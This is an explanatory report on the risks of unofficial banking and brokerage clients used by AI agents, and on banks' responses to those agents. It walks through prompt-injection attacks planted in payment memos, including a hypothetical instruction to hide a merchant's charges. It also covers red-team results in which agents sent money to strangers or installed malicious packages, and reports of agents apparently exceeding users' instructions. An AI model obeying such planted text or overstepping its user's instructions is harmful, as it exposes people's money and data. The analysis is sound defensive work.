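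Reading a package's public source code may not reveal an attack. The public code for aiocpa was clean, and dYdX said the code on its GitHub page was too. Another package in the June Polymarket campaign was harmless when first downloaded, then replaced itself with a malicious version during installation, so a scan of the original file would have missed it. The harmful code can also be in a dependency. ReversingLabs found that an autonomous crypto trading agent on npm used a package that was presented as a data validation tool but stole any secrets it could find. Someone who read only the agent's own code would have seen what looked like a call to a validation tool.

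Professional researchers are much better than casual users at spotting malicious code, but not consistently. Both aiocpa and lotusbail hid their malicious code under layers of encoding, yet aiocpa's was caught after a day and lotusbail's after six months. Part of the reason may be that aiocpa's malware was a single large block that ran as soon as a program loaded the package, whereas lotusbail's was built into its message-handling code.

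### The attacks that suit a financial client

Hostile forks are probably the biggest danger specific to unofficial financial clients. A login change can break a client and send users looking for a new maintainer, as happened with Monarch. A thief who published the first working fix wouldn't need a misleading package name. Users would enter their credentials voluntarily, and their accounts would load again.

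Attackers could also hijack a client's releases. Many of these clients depend on one person's publishing account, and some installation instructions fetch the newest version. PyPI has required a second factor for publishers' accounts since the start of 2024, but a stolen publishing token works without it. People might also take longer to notice a malicious release of a small client. Robinhood-mcp has 159 downloads a week, or about one an hour, so a malicious version would have reached one or two computers in the 79 minutes before the first report about LiteLLM. That would limit the early harm, but with so few users to notice it, the malicious version could stay up for weeks unless a researcher's scanner caught it.

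An attacker who hijacks a widely used dependency can harm robinhood-mcp's users without having heard of the package. For someone who picks a client carefully and never changes it, this is probably the more likely cause of a loss.

Lookalike names work best when many people are searching for a tool, so Polymarket is a better target than a card company in Israel. Any client could have a hostile maintainer, though PyPI describes the pattern seen in aiocpa as relatively rare. Even if its first dozen releases are clean, a new client from an anonymous account deserves more suspicion than one from a developer with years of public work and a reputation to lose.

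### The evidence on banks, brokerages and budgeting apps

The closest known case to a compromised bank client is Sicoob.Sdk, a fake toolkit for Sicoob, a large group of financial cooperatives in Brazil. Businesses can use Sicoob's official API to automate payments. In May 2026 researchers found the package on NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET software, where it was posing as Sicoob's own. It had nearly 500 downloads, according to The Hacker News (2026). When a business started the client, the package sent the attacker the business's client ID, security certificate and certificate password, which together could let the attacker impersonate the business to Sicoob. The linked GitHub page contained no malicious code, and Google's AI search had presented the package as a legitimate library. NuGet has since blocked the package.

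Sicoob.Sdk shows that thieves will build a working trap for bank credentials, but it imitated an official toolkit for businesses. Other malicious packages with financial names also seem to have been aimed at companies:

- On July 7, 2026, attackers published 17 packages posing as tools from the payments company Paysafe and its brands Skrill and Neteller, by the count of Corgea (2026). The one named skrill reported successful payments while collecting secrets, as OSV's *MAL-2026-10542* (2026) records.
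- A malicious package called robinhood-internal-utils, listed in OSV's *MAL-2025-5277* (2025), had the version number 99.99.99. Attackers use such high numbers to make a company's systems choose their package over an internal one, so the likely targets were Robinhood's engineers.
- In 2023 attackers used npm packages against two banks, in what researchers called the first incidents of their kind, according to The Record's *Open-source supply chain attacks expand to the banking sector*.

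npm also removed a malicious package that used the name of the aggregator Plaid, as Socket's *react-plaid-sdk* page notes. None of these was an existing unofficial client that an attacker had altered to rob its users.

Thieves might prefer other targets to unofficial bank clients, which have few users, divided among many institutions. Someone with a stolen seed phrase can empty a cryptocurrency wallet immediately, and the owner usually can't get the money back. But a bank may demand another check before a transfer, or stop it afterwards.

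But the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that every client is clean. In October 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* described eight malicious packages, some of which the usual security advisories did not cover. Tools that check a project against those advisories can't warn about a package that isn't in them. DepScope lists no known vulnerabilities for monarchmoney, but that means only that nobody has reported one. Data theft through a budgeting client would be especially hard to notice because no money would go missing at first. If a fraudster used a family's transaction history months later, the family would have little reason to suspect the client.

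Lotusbail is therefore good evidence that this kind of attack can work, and nothing in the design of the Monarch, Robinhood or Israeli clients would prevent it. The case is much weaker evidence of how often such attacks will happen, because WhatsApp has far more users and a thief would have to make money from a bank login in a different way. The chance that any one person's client turns malicious this month is probably small, but a thief with a full brokerage login could take much more than a copy of someone's messages.

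## What do AI agents add to the danger?

The malicious packages described so far mostly caught people who had chosen and run them themselves, and who might have noticed something wrong. A personal AI agent can choose and install the software for its user, read whatever text comes back from the account, and keep using the login for months. Meanwhile, the user may be doing something else and not notice a problem.

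### When the agent does the installing

The documentation for robcerda's Monarch server says users of Meta's Muse can ask it to install the server. Muse downloads the code and registers the server with itself, so the user only has to log in. Jamiew's rival server, *monarch mcp*, comes with a paragraph to paste into any agent. The paragraph lists the package and the login details it needs. A user who types those details into the chat also sends them to the AI company.

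In both cases the user has at least chosen the project. A user who says only "connect to my Monarch account" leaves the agent to choose among a dozen similarly named projects. How well agents choose is unclear, but there is good evidence on the related question of whether they notice when a project's setup instructions lead to a bad package. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) asked coding agents to install everything a Python project needed, without mentioning security. They tested twelve kinds of trap on nine combinations of a model and a harness, the program that lets a model run commands.

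The agents caught obvious misspellings, such as "tranformers", in nearly every run. They did worse with "azurecore", a plausible variant of the real package azure-core. Cursor installed it in 28 of 30 runs, but Claude Opus 4.8 never did. When the instructions pointed to an unfamiliar package server on the public internet, six of the nine combinations installed from it every time. Bagmar and Saraf did not test installs straight from GitHub, which is how users get 312-dev's Monarch fork, but agents that trust an unknown server may well trust an unknown GitHub account too.

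In one reassuring result, every agent refused to install a package when the only reason to do so was an error message. That caution could protect Monarch users from the missing-module error that leads people to the abandoned library. But the package in the test was unrelated to the project, so an agent might still accept one whose name matches exactly.

*Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people across 117,062 dependency changes in real projects. Agents chose versions with known vulnerabilities slightly more often than people did (2.46% of the time versus 1.64%), though a vulnerable package is not the same as a malicious one.

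In at least one real incident, the crypto trading agent mentioned earlier got its fake data validation tool through a code change that Claude Opus co-authored on February 28, 2026. Pezo (2026) reports in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* that the change added a cryptocurrency package that contained no malware itself but depended on a package that did. The attackers, whom Pezo links to North Korea, published 60 packages over seven months. Pezo suspects that they wrote the packages' boastful descriptions for coding agents, since an attacker can test a description on a model before publishing it. Pezo infers this from the packages, and a human developer might also have chosen the package that Claude Opus helped add.

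### Package names that models invent

Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these names and publish malware under it, a trick known as slopsquatting. Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts in April 2026 on five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model. Across 199,840 answers, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist. The best model of 2024 had a rate of 3.59%, so commercial models had barely improved, though DeepSeek had caught up with them. Stronger models have come out since, and these rates may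 not apply to them.

Churilov's earlier estimates were about a fifth higher, largely because they included correct code in which the module and package names differ. Monarch's community library has the same mismatch, so an agent can write a correct import line and then install the wrong package by assuming it has the module's name.

Attackers don't yet seem to be exploiting invented names on a large scale. Churilov tracked 2,282 of these names, and 25 were registered within about six months. One is known to have carried malware, but Churilov did not inspect the files of most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

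Churilov tested models that could not look anything up, but agents usually can. Park's *Slopsquatting*, which reports a 2025 test by the security company Trend Micro, found that coding agents invented roughly half as many package names as models alone, and that live lookups cut the number further. Park ran the agents on only the ten worst of 100 tasks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. A lookup also shows only that a package exists, so it does not help once an attacker has registered the invented name.

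People who run a small model on their own computer, perhaps to keep their finances private, may face a higher rate of invented package names. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested local coding models in 385 runs and flagged 179 of 823 package names as invented. Only half of the flagged names, or about 11% of all the names, were missing from PyPI. The other flagged names existed but had suspicious-looking details, and some resembled a better-known project, such as "pil" for Pillow.

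### What researchers found on skill marketplaces

OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that went viral in early 2026, gets new abilities from skills, which are add-ons made of written instructions and often code. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), anyone with an account more than a week old could publish skills on ClawHub, its public marketplace, at the time. Koi, the company that exposed lotusbail, reported on February 1 that 341 of the 2,857 skills it had examined were malicious. Four days later the count had reached at least 1,184, from twelve accounts. The malicious skills installed malware that stole saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallet data and keys to AI services. The attackers had inflated the skills' download counts and ratings to rank them above legitimate ones.

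Later counts found a much smaller share. For *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 66,157 ClawHub skills collected on April 20 and reviewed the flagged ones by hand. They also cite a count by the security company Snyk, which covered ClawHub and another marketplace.

| Count | Skills examined | Flagged at first | Judged malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 | No separate figure | 341 (12%) |
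| Snyk | 3,984 | 1,467 with at least one security issue (37%) | 76 (1.9%) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 | 2,473 (3.7%) | 627 (0.9%) |

About three quarters of the skills that Zhao and colleagues' scanner flagged were not confirmed as malicious, although around 80% of its flags were correct in a trial on 234 skills. The difference is mostly because half the skills in the trial were malicious, compared with perhaps one in a hundred on ClawHub. When so few skills are malicious, even a small rate of false alarms produces more false alarms than real finds. The true number of malicious skills could be higher than 627, because nobody reviewed the 63,684 skills that the scanner passed.

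The fall from 12% to 0.9% is a poor measure of how much safer a typical skill became, because ClawHub had grown enormously, the teams used different methods, and two publishers accounted for 88% of the malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed. Cleanup did work for the known cases, since only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in the registry by mid-July.

An agent that checks a skill's safety rating before installing it may get different ratings from different scanners. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that three scanners gave conflicting ratings for 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they all covered. User feedback is no substitute, because 78% of skills had no stars or comments.

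Of 703 malicious skills collected for *MalSkillBench* (2026), 86% told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. Others could disguise credential theft as part of setting up a login. These tricks suit financial tools because a genuine Monarch or Robinhood skill also needs extra software and a login.

Research on MCP servers has mostly measured accidental flaws. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reviewed 119 public vulnerability records and confirmed 24 flaws, most of critical or high severity. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 flaws across 45 servers. Both started from reported flaws, so neither can show what share of servers is unsafe.

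*Exposed by Design* (2026) looked for servers that anyone on the internet could reach. It confirmed about 640 in July and tested 414 of them. A server like robcerda's doesn't check who is calling it, so if it were exposed, a stranger who found the address could read the household's finances without a password. Robcerda warns users to put a login in front of the server before opening it to other machines.

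### Instructions hidden in a payment memo

A model receives the user's question and the data from its tools as text, and it can mistake part of the data for an instruction. Prompt injection attacks exploit this by planting instructions in the data. Bank records are an easy place to plant them, because anyone who can send someone a payment can add text to that person's transaction history.

Suppose an attacker sends one cent to a Monarch user whose agent has all 67 of robcerda's tools, and writes in the memo that AI assistants should hide all purchases from a certain shop. The bank records the payment, and the aggregator passes the description to Monarch. When the user later asks about last month's groceries, the agent calls get_transactions, which can return the original statement text along with each amount. If the model follows the memo's instruction, it calls create_transaction_rule, which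 can hide a merchant's transactions from reports, and then gives the user the correct grocery total. When the attacker later uses the user's stolen card at that shop, the charges are missing from the household's spending reports.

This hypothetical example requires no malicious package or stolen Monarch password. It could fail if the bank shortened the memo, the model ignored it, or the user refused to approve the new rule. But robcerda warns that a memo or merchant name can influence the model, and recommends manual approval for every tool that changes data. In read-only mode, the agent could not create the rule, but it could still give the user a false answer or leak data through another tool such as email. An agent with pyhood-mcp could place a stock order instead of creating a rule.

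Two security companies have shown that payment text can manipulate real banking assistants. One of them, Blue41, sent €0.02 to a customer of a European bank, with instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked the bank's AI assistant about recent transactions, the assistant displayed a fake request to log in again, inside the bank's own app. The bank had filters against such attacks, but the text looked too ordinary to trigger them. Blue41, which sells monitoring for AI assistants, says the bank has fixed the problem.

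Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes an attack on the AI assistant at the researchers' own business bank. The researchers split a piece of code between two one-cent transfers, and when the assistant repeated it in the chat, the browser ran it with the customer's login. This test was not entirely realistic because they repeated some of the instructions in their own question, but a version hidden in a PDF invoice needed only an ordinary request to add the payee. The bank fixed the flaw two days after the researchers reported it. The flaw was partly in how the bank's website displayed the assistant's answers, so other chat programs won't necessarily have it.

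Laboratory tests have had mixed results. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) showed that messages that addressed the model by name and pretended to come from the user could extract personal data from a simulated banking agent. In a trace published in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), a user asked a simulated bank agent how much a New Year's gift had cost. The agent followed an instruction hidden in the bank data, sent $10.99 to a stranger's account and named the user's music subscription in the payment. It then correctly reported that the gift had cost $200. That agent ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model.

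Defenses help, at least against known attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that a filter between the agent and its tools greatly reduced successful attacks on one standard test, but questioned whether such tests are demanding enough. In a 2026 study by Qu and colleagues, which Bagmar and Saraf cite, openly malicious instructions never worked on well-defended coding agents, but the same attack hidden in documentation succeeded in 11.6% to 33.5% of cases.

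Signed payment approvals don't solve the problem either. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which an agent needs a cryptographically signed authorization to buy something. Text hidden in product descriptions changed which product the agent favored before anyone signed, so a valid signature approved a product the attacker had chosen.

Prompt injection through financial data is therefore well demonstrated. But none of these tests used an unofficial client with one of the newest models, so any estimate of how likely the memo in the Monarch example is to work is a guess.

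### Running with nobody watching

The command-line Monarch client *mmoney-cli*, which its PyPI page describes as "Built for humans and AI agents", ranks storing the authenticator secret first among its login methods, for "Full automation". Pyhood, as described earlier, renews its Robinhood session without anyone's approval. Both save the user from logging in repeatedly, but this also removes a chance to notice something odd.

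Storing mmoney-cli's tokens in the system keychain gives little protection, although the tool's developer says that tokens there are "not accessible to agents". If no keychain is available, the client saves the session in an ordinary file. And an agent that can run mmoney-cli can use it to delete a transaction without seeing the token.

Bagmar and Saraf have some evidence that a pause before each command matters. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same project, rigged with an untrusted package source, in two harnesses. In Claude Code, which shows each command for approval before running it, Opus caught the source in all ten runs. In Copilot CLI, which they had set to run commands immediately, it caught the source in nine of 30. But when they used a different package source and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model caught it in all ten Copilot CLI runs and none of the Claude Code runs, apparently because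 Copilot CLI gives its models more security guidance. The experiment also measured only what the model noticed during the pause, so it doesn't show whether a person would have noticed anything.

People may approve whatever the agent proposes. Researchers at Princeton University planted false information in the memory of cryptocurrency agents. Requiring confirmation hardly helped, because the agent asked for permission but offered the attacker's address as the default. Additional training reduced the attack success rate to about 2%, but only on simpler tasks.

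Unattended software can also pick up a malicious update before anyone hears about it. A job that fetched the newest LiteLLM once a day, at a random time, would have had roughly a one in ten chance of getting a malicious version during the March attack. An hourly job would almost certainly have got one.

Ordinary scheduled scripts have had that problem for years, but a script that downloads transactions every night processes them the same way whatever the memos contain. An agent bases its next step partly on what it reads. As banks have reported, it may also exceed its instructions even without an attacker.

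### When the agent is more careful than its user

People are not very good at checking packages. Bagmar and Saraf cite an experiment in which Tschacher published packages under misspelled names and counted 45,334 installations in two weeks. They also found more than 960 projects on GitHub that list "tdqm", a misspelling of the popular package tqdm. Their agents caught most errors of this kind, but one installed tdqm and, when asked about it later, explained in full the checks it had skipped.

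An agent can also read the code before running it, which hardly any users of a budgeting tool will do. In the tests where Opus 4.8 refused the untrusted package, it downloaded the file without installing it, unpacked it and found code that collected passwords and keys. Checking the downloaded file would help against an attack like aiocpa, which reading the code on GitHub could not reveal. But according to Pezo, the group behind the trading-agent incident has moved its malware into compiled files that models can't easily read.

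A well-designed MCP server keeps the login away from the model. With robcerda's server, the user logs in through a separate terminal window and the model receives only the financial data, so a hidden instruction can't make it reveal the password. Another Monarch server, listed on Glama with 44 tools, also keeps its token in the system keychain and blocks changes until the user allows them. Both are much safer than giving the password to an agent that controls a browser. But as described earlier, a malicious package inside the server could still reach the session, and possibly so could an agent that can run its own programs.

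An agent's effect on risk depends on what the user would have done without it. An agent that inspects a package before installing it may make things safer for a user who would otherwise have installed the first search result and pasted in a password. But a user who already runs a carefully chosen client, fixed at a known version, takes on new risk by letting an agent use it unattended, especially if the agent can make changes.

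## How have banks responded, from screen scrapers to AI agents?

Banks have argued for more than twenty years with companies that log in as the banks' customers. Typically a bank blocked the logins or sued, customers complained, and the bank and the company eventually signed a contract for safer access. In October 2026 several large US banks and brokerages said they were blocking AI agents too. Some of those agents come from companies that can also sign a contract, but an unofficial client usually has no company behind it to sign one.

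### How sharing a bank password became normal

Yodlee, a California company founded in 1999, was one of the first to collect people's account data on a large scale. A customer gave Yodlee the username and password for each account. Its servers then logged in, read the pages and combined the data into one list of balances and transactions. Many of Yodlee's clients were banks, which used the service to show customers their accounts elsewhere. In doing so, banks helped accustom people to sharing their passwords, which they now tell customers never to do.

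Mint made it common for people to give their bank passwords to another company. The free budgeting site opened in 2007, at first using Yodlee's connections, and users typed in their passwords to get a chart of their spending. The software company Intuit bought Mint in 2009 for about $170 million and closed it in 2024. Many of its users moved to Monarch, which was co-founded by Mint's first product manager.

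Plaid, founded in 2013, sold other developers a connection to bank accounts instead of running a budgeting site. The payment app Venmo and many others put Plaid's login window inside their apps. Customers linking a checking account saw their bank's name and entered their password, often without realizing that a third company was involved.

### Blocks, lawsuits and a settlement

The first big confrontation came in November 2015, when The Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had been interrupting the flow of data to Mint and similar sites. The banks complained that constant automated logins strained their servers and that storing customers' passwords in one place was a security risk. Customers mostly noticed that their budgets had stopped updating. Access came back, and contracts became the longer-term solution. In January 2017 JPMorgan and Intuit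 agreed that Mint would fetch Chase data through an API, without the customer's password, and Wells Fargo made a similar deal with Intuit soon afterwards.

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had set out the bank's case in his April 2016 letter to shareholders. He wrote that aggregators took far more data than they needed, and warned that if an employee at one of them used a customer's password to steal, the customer would bear the loss, not the bank. He said something very similar about AI agents ten years later.

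In 2019 PNC, a large Pittsburgh bank, tightened its login security, and many of its customers could no longer link their accounts to Venmo and other apps through Plaid. PNC objected that aggregators such as Plaid kept account numbers indefinitely, often without the customer knowing. The security concern was real, since anyone with an account number and a routing number can try to pull money from the account. But PNC told customers who complained that they could use Zelle, a payment network it owns with other large banks, which made it easy to suspect that it was also protecting its own product.

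The next disputes were about Plaid's login window. TD Bank sued Plaid in October 2020 and PNC sued that December. Both said the window copied their names, logos and colors closely enough for customers to think they were logging in to the bank itself. These were trademark cases, so even a win for the banks would have settled only how the window may look, not whether an aggregator may log in with a password the customer knowingly gave it.

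Customers sued Plaid too, in a California class action. They said it had obtained their logins through those lookalike windows and collected more of their financial history than the apps needed. Plaid denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2021 to pay $58 million, and a judge gave final approval in July 2022. Plaid also agreed to delete some of the data, collect less and explain its role more clearly. Tens of millions of people were eligible for a share of the money, so these changes were probably worth more to most of them than the small payments.

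### Bank-run APIs, and who pays for them

By then the large banks were building APIs for aggregators. These used OAuth, so aggregators no longer needed the customer's password. Truist, another large US bank, signed an agreement with Plaid for this kind of access in March 2026, according to American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* (2026). Truist and Plaid will also share warning signs of fraud from their networks. JPMorgan, Wells Fargo, Citi and many others signed similar agreements with aggregators without waiting for the US open-banking rule, which is held up in court.

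Screen scraping hasn't disappeared, though. In October 2025 Wells Fargo sent two letters to Trustly, another data aggregator, demanding that it stop scraping and using the bank's logos. PNC also told Trustly to stop. Both banks wanted Trustly to connect through Akoya, a company that runs API connections for banks. American Banker reported in April 2026 that Trustly had dropped the Wells Fargo logos but kept scraping.

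Akoya has urged the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to ban screen scraping altogether. It argues that without a ban, banks have to pay for expensive APIs while their customers remain exposed to scraping. This is a reasonable point, but Akoya would gain business from a ban, and the banks that own part of it might benefit too. PNC and Wells Fargo were among its owners when it became an independent company in 2020.

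The dispute then shifted from passwords to fees. In July 2025 news emerged that JPMorgan planned to charge aggregators for using its API, which had been free. That September JPMorgan and Plaid announced a renewed agreement under which Plaid pays, but neither company published the price. By April 2026 JPMorgan had agreements covering all the aggregator traffic on its API.

Banks say the fees pay for building, maintaining and protecting the connections. Fintech trade groups reply that the largest banks want to "crush competition" and that consumers will end up paying. It is hard to say who is right without knowing the price. A fee that covers the cost of the servers would be unremarkable, but a much higher one would let a bank decide which competing apps can afford to operate.

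A volunteer who maintains a free client can't take part in any of this. The volunteer has no revenue to pay JPMorgan's fee, and the bank probably wouldn't negotiate a data agreement with someone it knows only by a GitHub username. Unless the client goes through an aggregator, it still depends on the customer's password, which banks have spent a decade trying to keep out of third-party software.

### The restrictions of October 2026

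Meta launched its agent Muse in September 2026, with personal finance as one of its main attractions. Muse reads balances, transactions and investments through Plaid, without needing the customer's bank password. Other agents can log in to websites with passwords the user gives them. Later that month, a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

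On October 13 Dimon told investors that JPMorgan would not let "just any outside agent" into its systems, adding, "You don't want rogue agents." The bank's stated policy is narrower than a complete ban. In *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026), a spokesperson said that JPMorgan turns away agents it detects using a customer's banking credentials, but supports data sharing through open-banking providers. Muse's connection through Plaid seems to be the kind of sharing the bank supports. Meta declined to tell Hong whether Muse could still offer financial help if more banks took further steps, and pointed instead to Poppy, a protocol it is developing for agents to identify themselves.

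JPMorgan's chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, said that the bank blocks some credential-sharing services that let agents move money, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). The executives also said that customers could be liable if an agent with their login did something they didn't want, and that JPMorgan was working on a safer way to give agents access.

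Schwab, one of the largest US brokerages, followed two days later. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said on an earnings call that the firm was blocking agents that tried to log in for clients. At a conference on October 28, he said that a particular agent might try to log in 30, 40 or 50 times a week, the only figure that any of these firms has given on the record. Cohen (2026) reports in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* that Wurster took this as a sign that few clients want to hand over their credentials. The number is tiny for a firm with tens of millions of accounts, but it can include only the attempts that Schwab recognized.

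Bank of America and Citi imposed limits too. By the end of the month, Bank of America was telling customers to stop sharing their banking passwords with AI agents, according to *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords* (Collins, 2026).

Some firms have instead given AI agents official access. Since May, Robinhood has let agents trade stocks and make card purchases without the customer approving each one. Scalable Capital, a German bank and investment platform, opened to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August. It requires customers to approve every trade and doesn't let the assistants make payments or withdraw money.

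### What banks found in customers' accounts

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on October 22, reported that major US banks had detected outside agents operating in customers' accounts. These customers had generally given an agent their login, which most banks' rules forbid, but some agents had phoned call centers or seemed to act independently of the user's instructions. Bank executives described the situation as horrifying. Mills named Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo as banks rushing to contain the risks, and said that some banks knew of unauthorized access.

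Mills relied largely on unnamed sources, and Reuters said it could not immediately verify her report. Neither bank she quoted on the record confirmed it. Mills's sources said Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, but the bank's spokesperson said it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. Chase's spokesperson said only that customers shouldn't give anyone their usernames and passwords.

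Schwab's figures support the report's claim that agents log in, or try to, with customers' passwords. The claim that agents exceeded their instructions is much weaker because, according to Mills's own sources, many banks can't tell whether an agent's activity is what the user asked for. A bank can see that an agent requested a transfer or phoned the call center, but it can't see the conversation in which the customer may have told it to. Conversely, a hijacked agent might make a transfer that the user didn't ask for but that looks ordinary to the bank.

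Mills told CBS News, for *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026), that in many cases customers had given a password to an agent the bank hadn't vetted. None of these reports says whether the agents connected through a browser, an unofficial client or a commercial service that shares credentials. The reports are therefore good evidence that banks are worried about agents with passwords, but they don't show how often agents use volunteer-written code.

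### How a bank tells a customer from a program

Banks don't publish their methods in detail, since that would help thieves, but the general approach is well known. A bank checks the internet address a login comes from, whether the customer has used that device before, and what the browser or app reveals about itself. It also looks at behavior such as typing speed, mouse movements and the order in which someone opens pages. Software that fills in a form instantly and goes straight to the transaction history doesn't look much like a person. The bank usually combines these clues into a risk score. It lets a login with a low score continue, might ask for a code if the score is medium, and can end the session if it is high.

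This works best against a large service. An aggregator that scrapes accounts from its own data center makes thousands of logins from a small set of IP addresses, which no household does. Agents that run on their provider's servers can look similar. Once the bank recognizes the pattern, it can block the whole service or call the company to negotiate.

An unofficial client on the customer's own computer is much harder to detect. The login comes from the customer's home connection, perhaps on a machine that the bank already trusts, with the right password and a genuine second factor. If the client uses a private API, it sends nearly the same requests as the company's app, and the bank has no mouse movements to study. It may also fetch transactions only once a day, about as often as many customers check their accounts. A client that renews its own session, as pyhood does, looks like a customer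 who stays logged in.

A bank can look for subtler signs of an unofficial client, such as a request at exactly the same minute every night or a missing field that the real app always sends. It can also use the phone's operating system to verify that a request comes from the genuine app. But stricter checks can also flag customers who travel, use a password manager or rely on software for blind users, and a bank that locks out too many of them will get complaints.

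Even when a bank correctly detects an agent, it still has to work out whether the customer authorized it or whether it has gone rogue and got into the account, a question one executive raised with Mills. A thief using a stolen session can look the same as a retiree running a budgeting script. An opinion piece in Digital Transactions (2026), a payments trade magazine, argues that a customer's activity and an agent's carry different risks and almost certainly different liability. If so, a bank that can't tell them apart can't properly price or manage the risks of either.

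The blocks therefore probably affect commercial agents more than clients that run at home. They may even lead some customers to run a client at home instead. Someone whose commercial agent stops working at Chase could ask a coding agent for another way in and end up with a package that one stranger maintains. Packages built to get past bot defenses, such as one of the Israeli forks, also deprive the bank of a chance to apply extra checks when a program is using the account instead of the customer.

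### New terms in November

A bank that can't reliably keep agents out can still change its contract with the customer, as Wells Fargo did on November 24. Under the changes described in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, the bank may treat requests made through a third-party AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, and it can restrict or block certain tools. Customers are responsible for managing the tool's access and for what they let other people do in their accounts, including through Wells Fargo's own AI-powered tools.

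Several of the largest US banks have tightened their terms while building AI assistants of their own, and customers will have to answer for an agent's mistakes, according to the Swedish report *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026). The banks are telling customers that they are also on their own if an agent gets hacked, according to *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026). By the end of November, JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America had all warned customers that they could be liable (Hindustan Times, *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, 2026).

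It is unclear whether such terms hold up under consumer-protection law. In December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting these losses to customers. There is some precedent for banks having to back down. The opinion piece in Digital Transactions describes the fight over fraud on Zelle, where public pressure quickly changed assumptions about which losses were the customer's responsibility.

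Wells Fargo's notice also warns that the provider's privacy terms will apply to any information shared with an AI tool. That warning suits Muse or ChatGPT. But when someone runs an unofficial client under Claude Desktop, the client that holds the password probably has no provider, even though the model does. The client's author may not have published any privacy terms, and the packages it depends on almost certainly have none.

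### Security, fees and deposits

The banks' security argument is strong on passwords, which malicious packages can copy and which give an agent far more access than most tasks need. Banks also have reason to worry about who will pay if a transfer goes wrong. The customer will ask the bank for the money first, whatever the terms say, and the bank will have to investigate an instruction that came with the correct password.

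Critics can point out that the restrictions also benefit the banks' business. Most US checking accounts pay little or no interest, and a capable agent could move idle cash every night to whichever account pays the most. Schwab is particularly exposed because it makes much of its money from clients' uninvested cash. Shares in Schwab and LPL Financial, another brokerage, fell more than 6% in one session on fears about Muse. JPMorgan and Schwab are also developing their own tools for agents or clients. Schwab introduced its assistant, Charley, in late September, weeks before Wurster described the blocks. When JPMorgan customers switch from sharing a password to using a Plaid connection, they move to a channel for which Plaid pays the bank.

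What firms permit is limited evidence of their motives. Most banks already allow read-only access or are moving towards it, according to Mills, which they would be unlikely to do if they only wanted to keep agents away from their customers. Schwab gives Anthropic's Claude for Financial Advisors read-only access and allows some trading through AI models, but it won't let an agent move money because Wurster thinks that is too risky for both the client and the firm. Robinhood, which earns money when customers trade, lets agents trade without approval of each order. Each firm's view of acceptable risk suits the way it makes money, but money that has left an account is also harder to recover than money in a badly chosen stock, so a cautious firm with no financial interest in deposits might set the same limit as Schwab.

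On balance, banks are right to refuse agents that log in with a customer's password, whether or not they profit from the alternative. Their commercial motive is more a reason to be suspicious of that alternative. If a bank blocks password logins, charges a high price for its API and leaves out features that its own assistant has, customers lose more than security requires. JPMorgan says it is building a safer way for agents to connect. The price it sets, and whether a competitor's agent can do as much through that connection as the bank's own tools can, will be better evidence of its motives than anything its executives said in October.

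### What an aggregator has and a volunteer lacks

Yodlee, Intuit and Plaid held millions of people's bank passwords, which made them far more tempting targets than any hobby project. A client that runs on the user's own computer is the better design in this respect.

But all of the disputes described above depended on the aggregators being companies. TD and PNC had a company to sue, and Wells Fargo knew where to send its letters to Trustly. Plaid's users got a settlement because Plaid had money, lawyers and a business it wanted to keep. If robin_stocks leaked its users' passwords, the users could in theory sue its maintainer, but a person who gives software away probably can't compensate thousands of people. Many such projects also disclaim responsibility for losses, as robinhood-mcp does, and users of some clients would first have to find out who the maintainer is.

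Banks also relied heavily on contracts with aggregators. These can limit which data the aggregator takes, require security checks, set a deadline for reporting a breach and settle who pays for one. Banks usually also want proof of insurance. The maintainer of an unofficial client has typically promised none of this and is unlikely to have insurance that covers other people's bank accounts. The maintainer also couldn't make commitments on behalf of everyone who distributes the code. If Robinhood persuaded the developer of robin_stocks to withdraw it, hundreds of forks would remain.

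A bank that objects to an unofficial client can therefore change its website, try to block the logins, or turn to the customer, the only party it has a contract with. Wells Fargo's new terms take the last approach. They put the customer in roughly the position Plaid once occupied, but without Plaid's lawyers or the money for a settlement like its $58 million one.

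## Do open-banking rules protect someone who uses an unofficial client?

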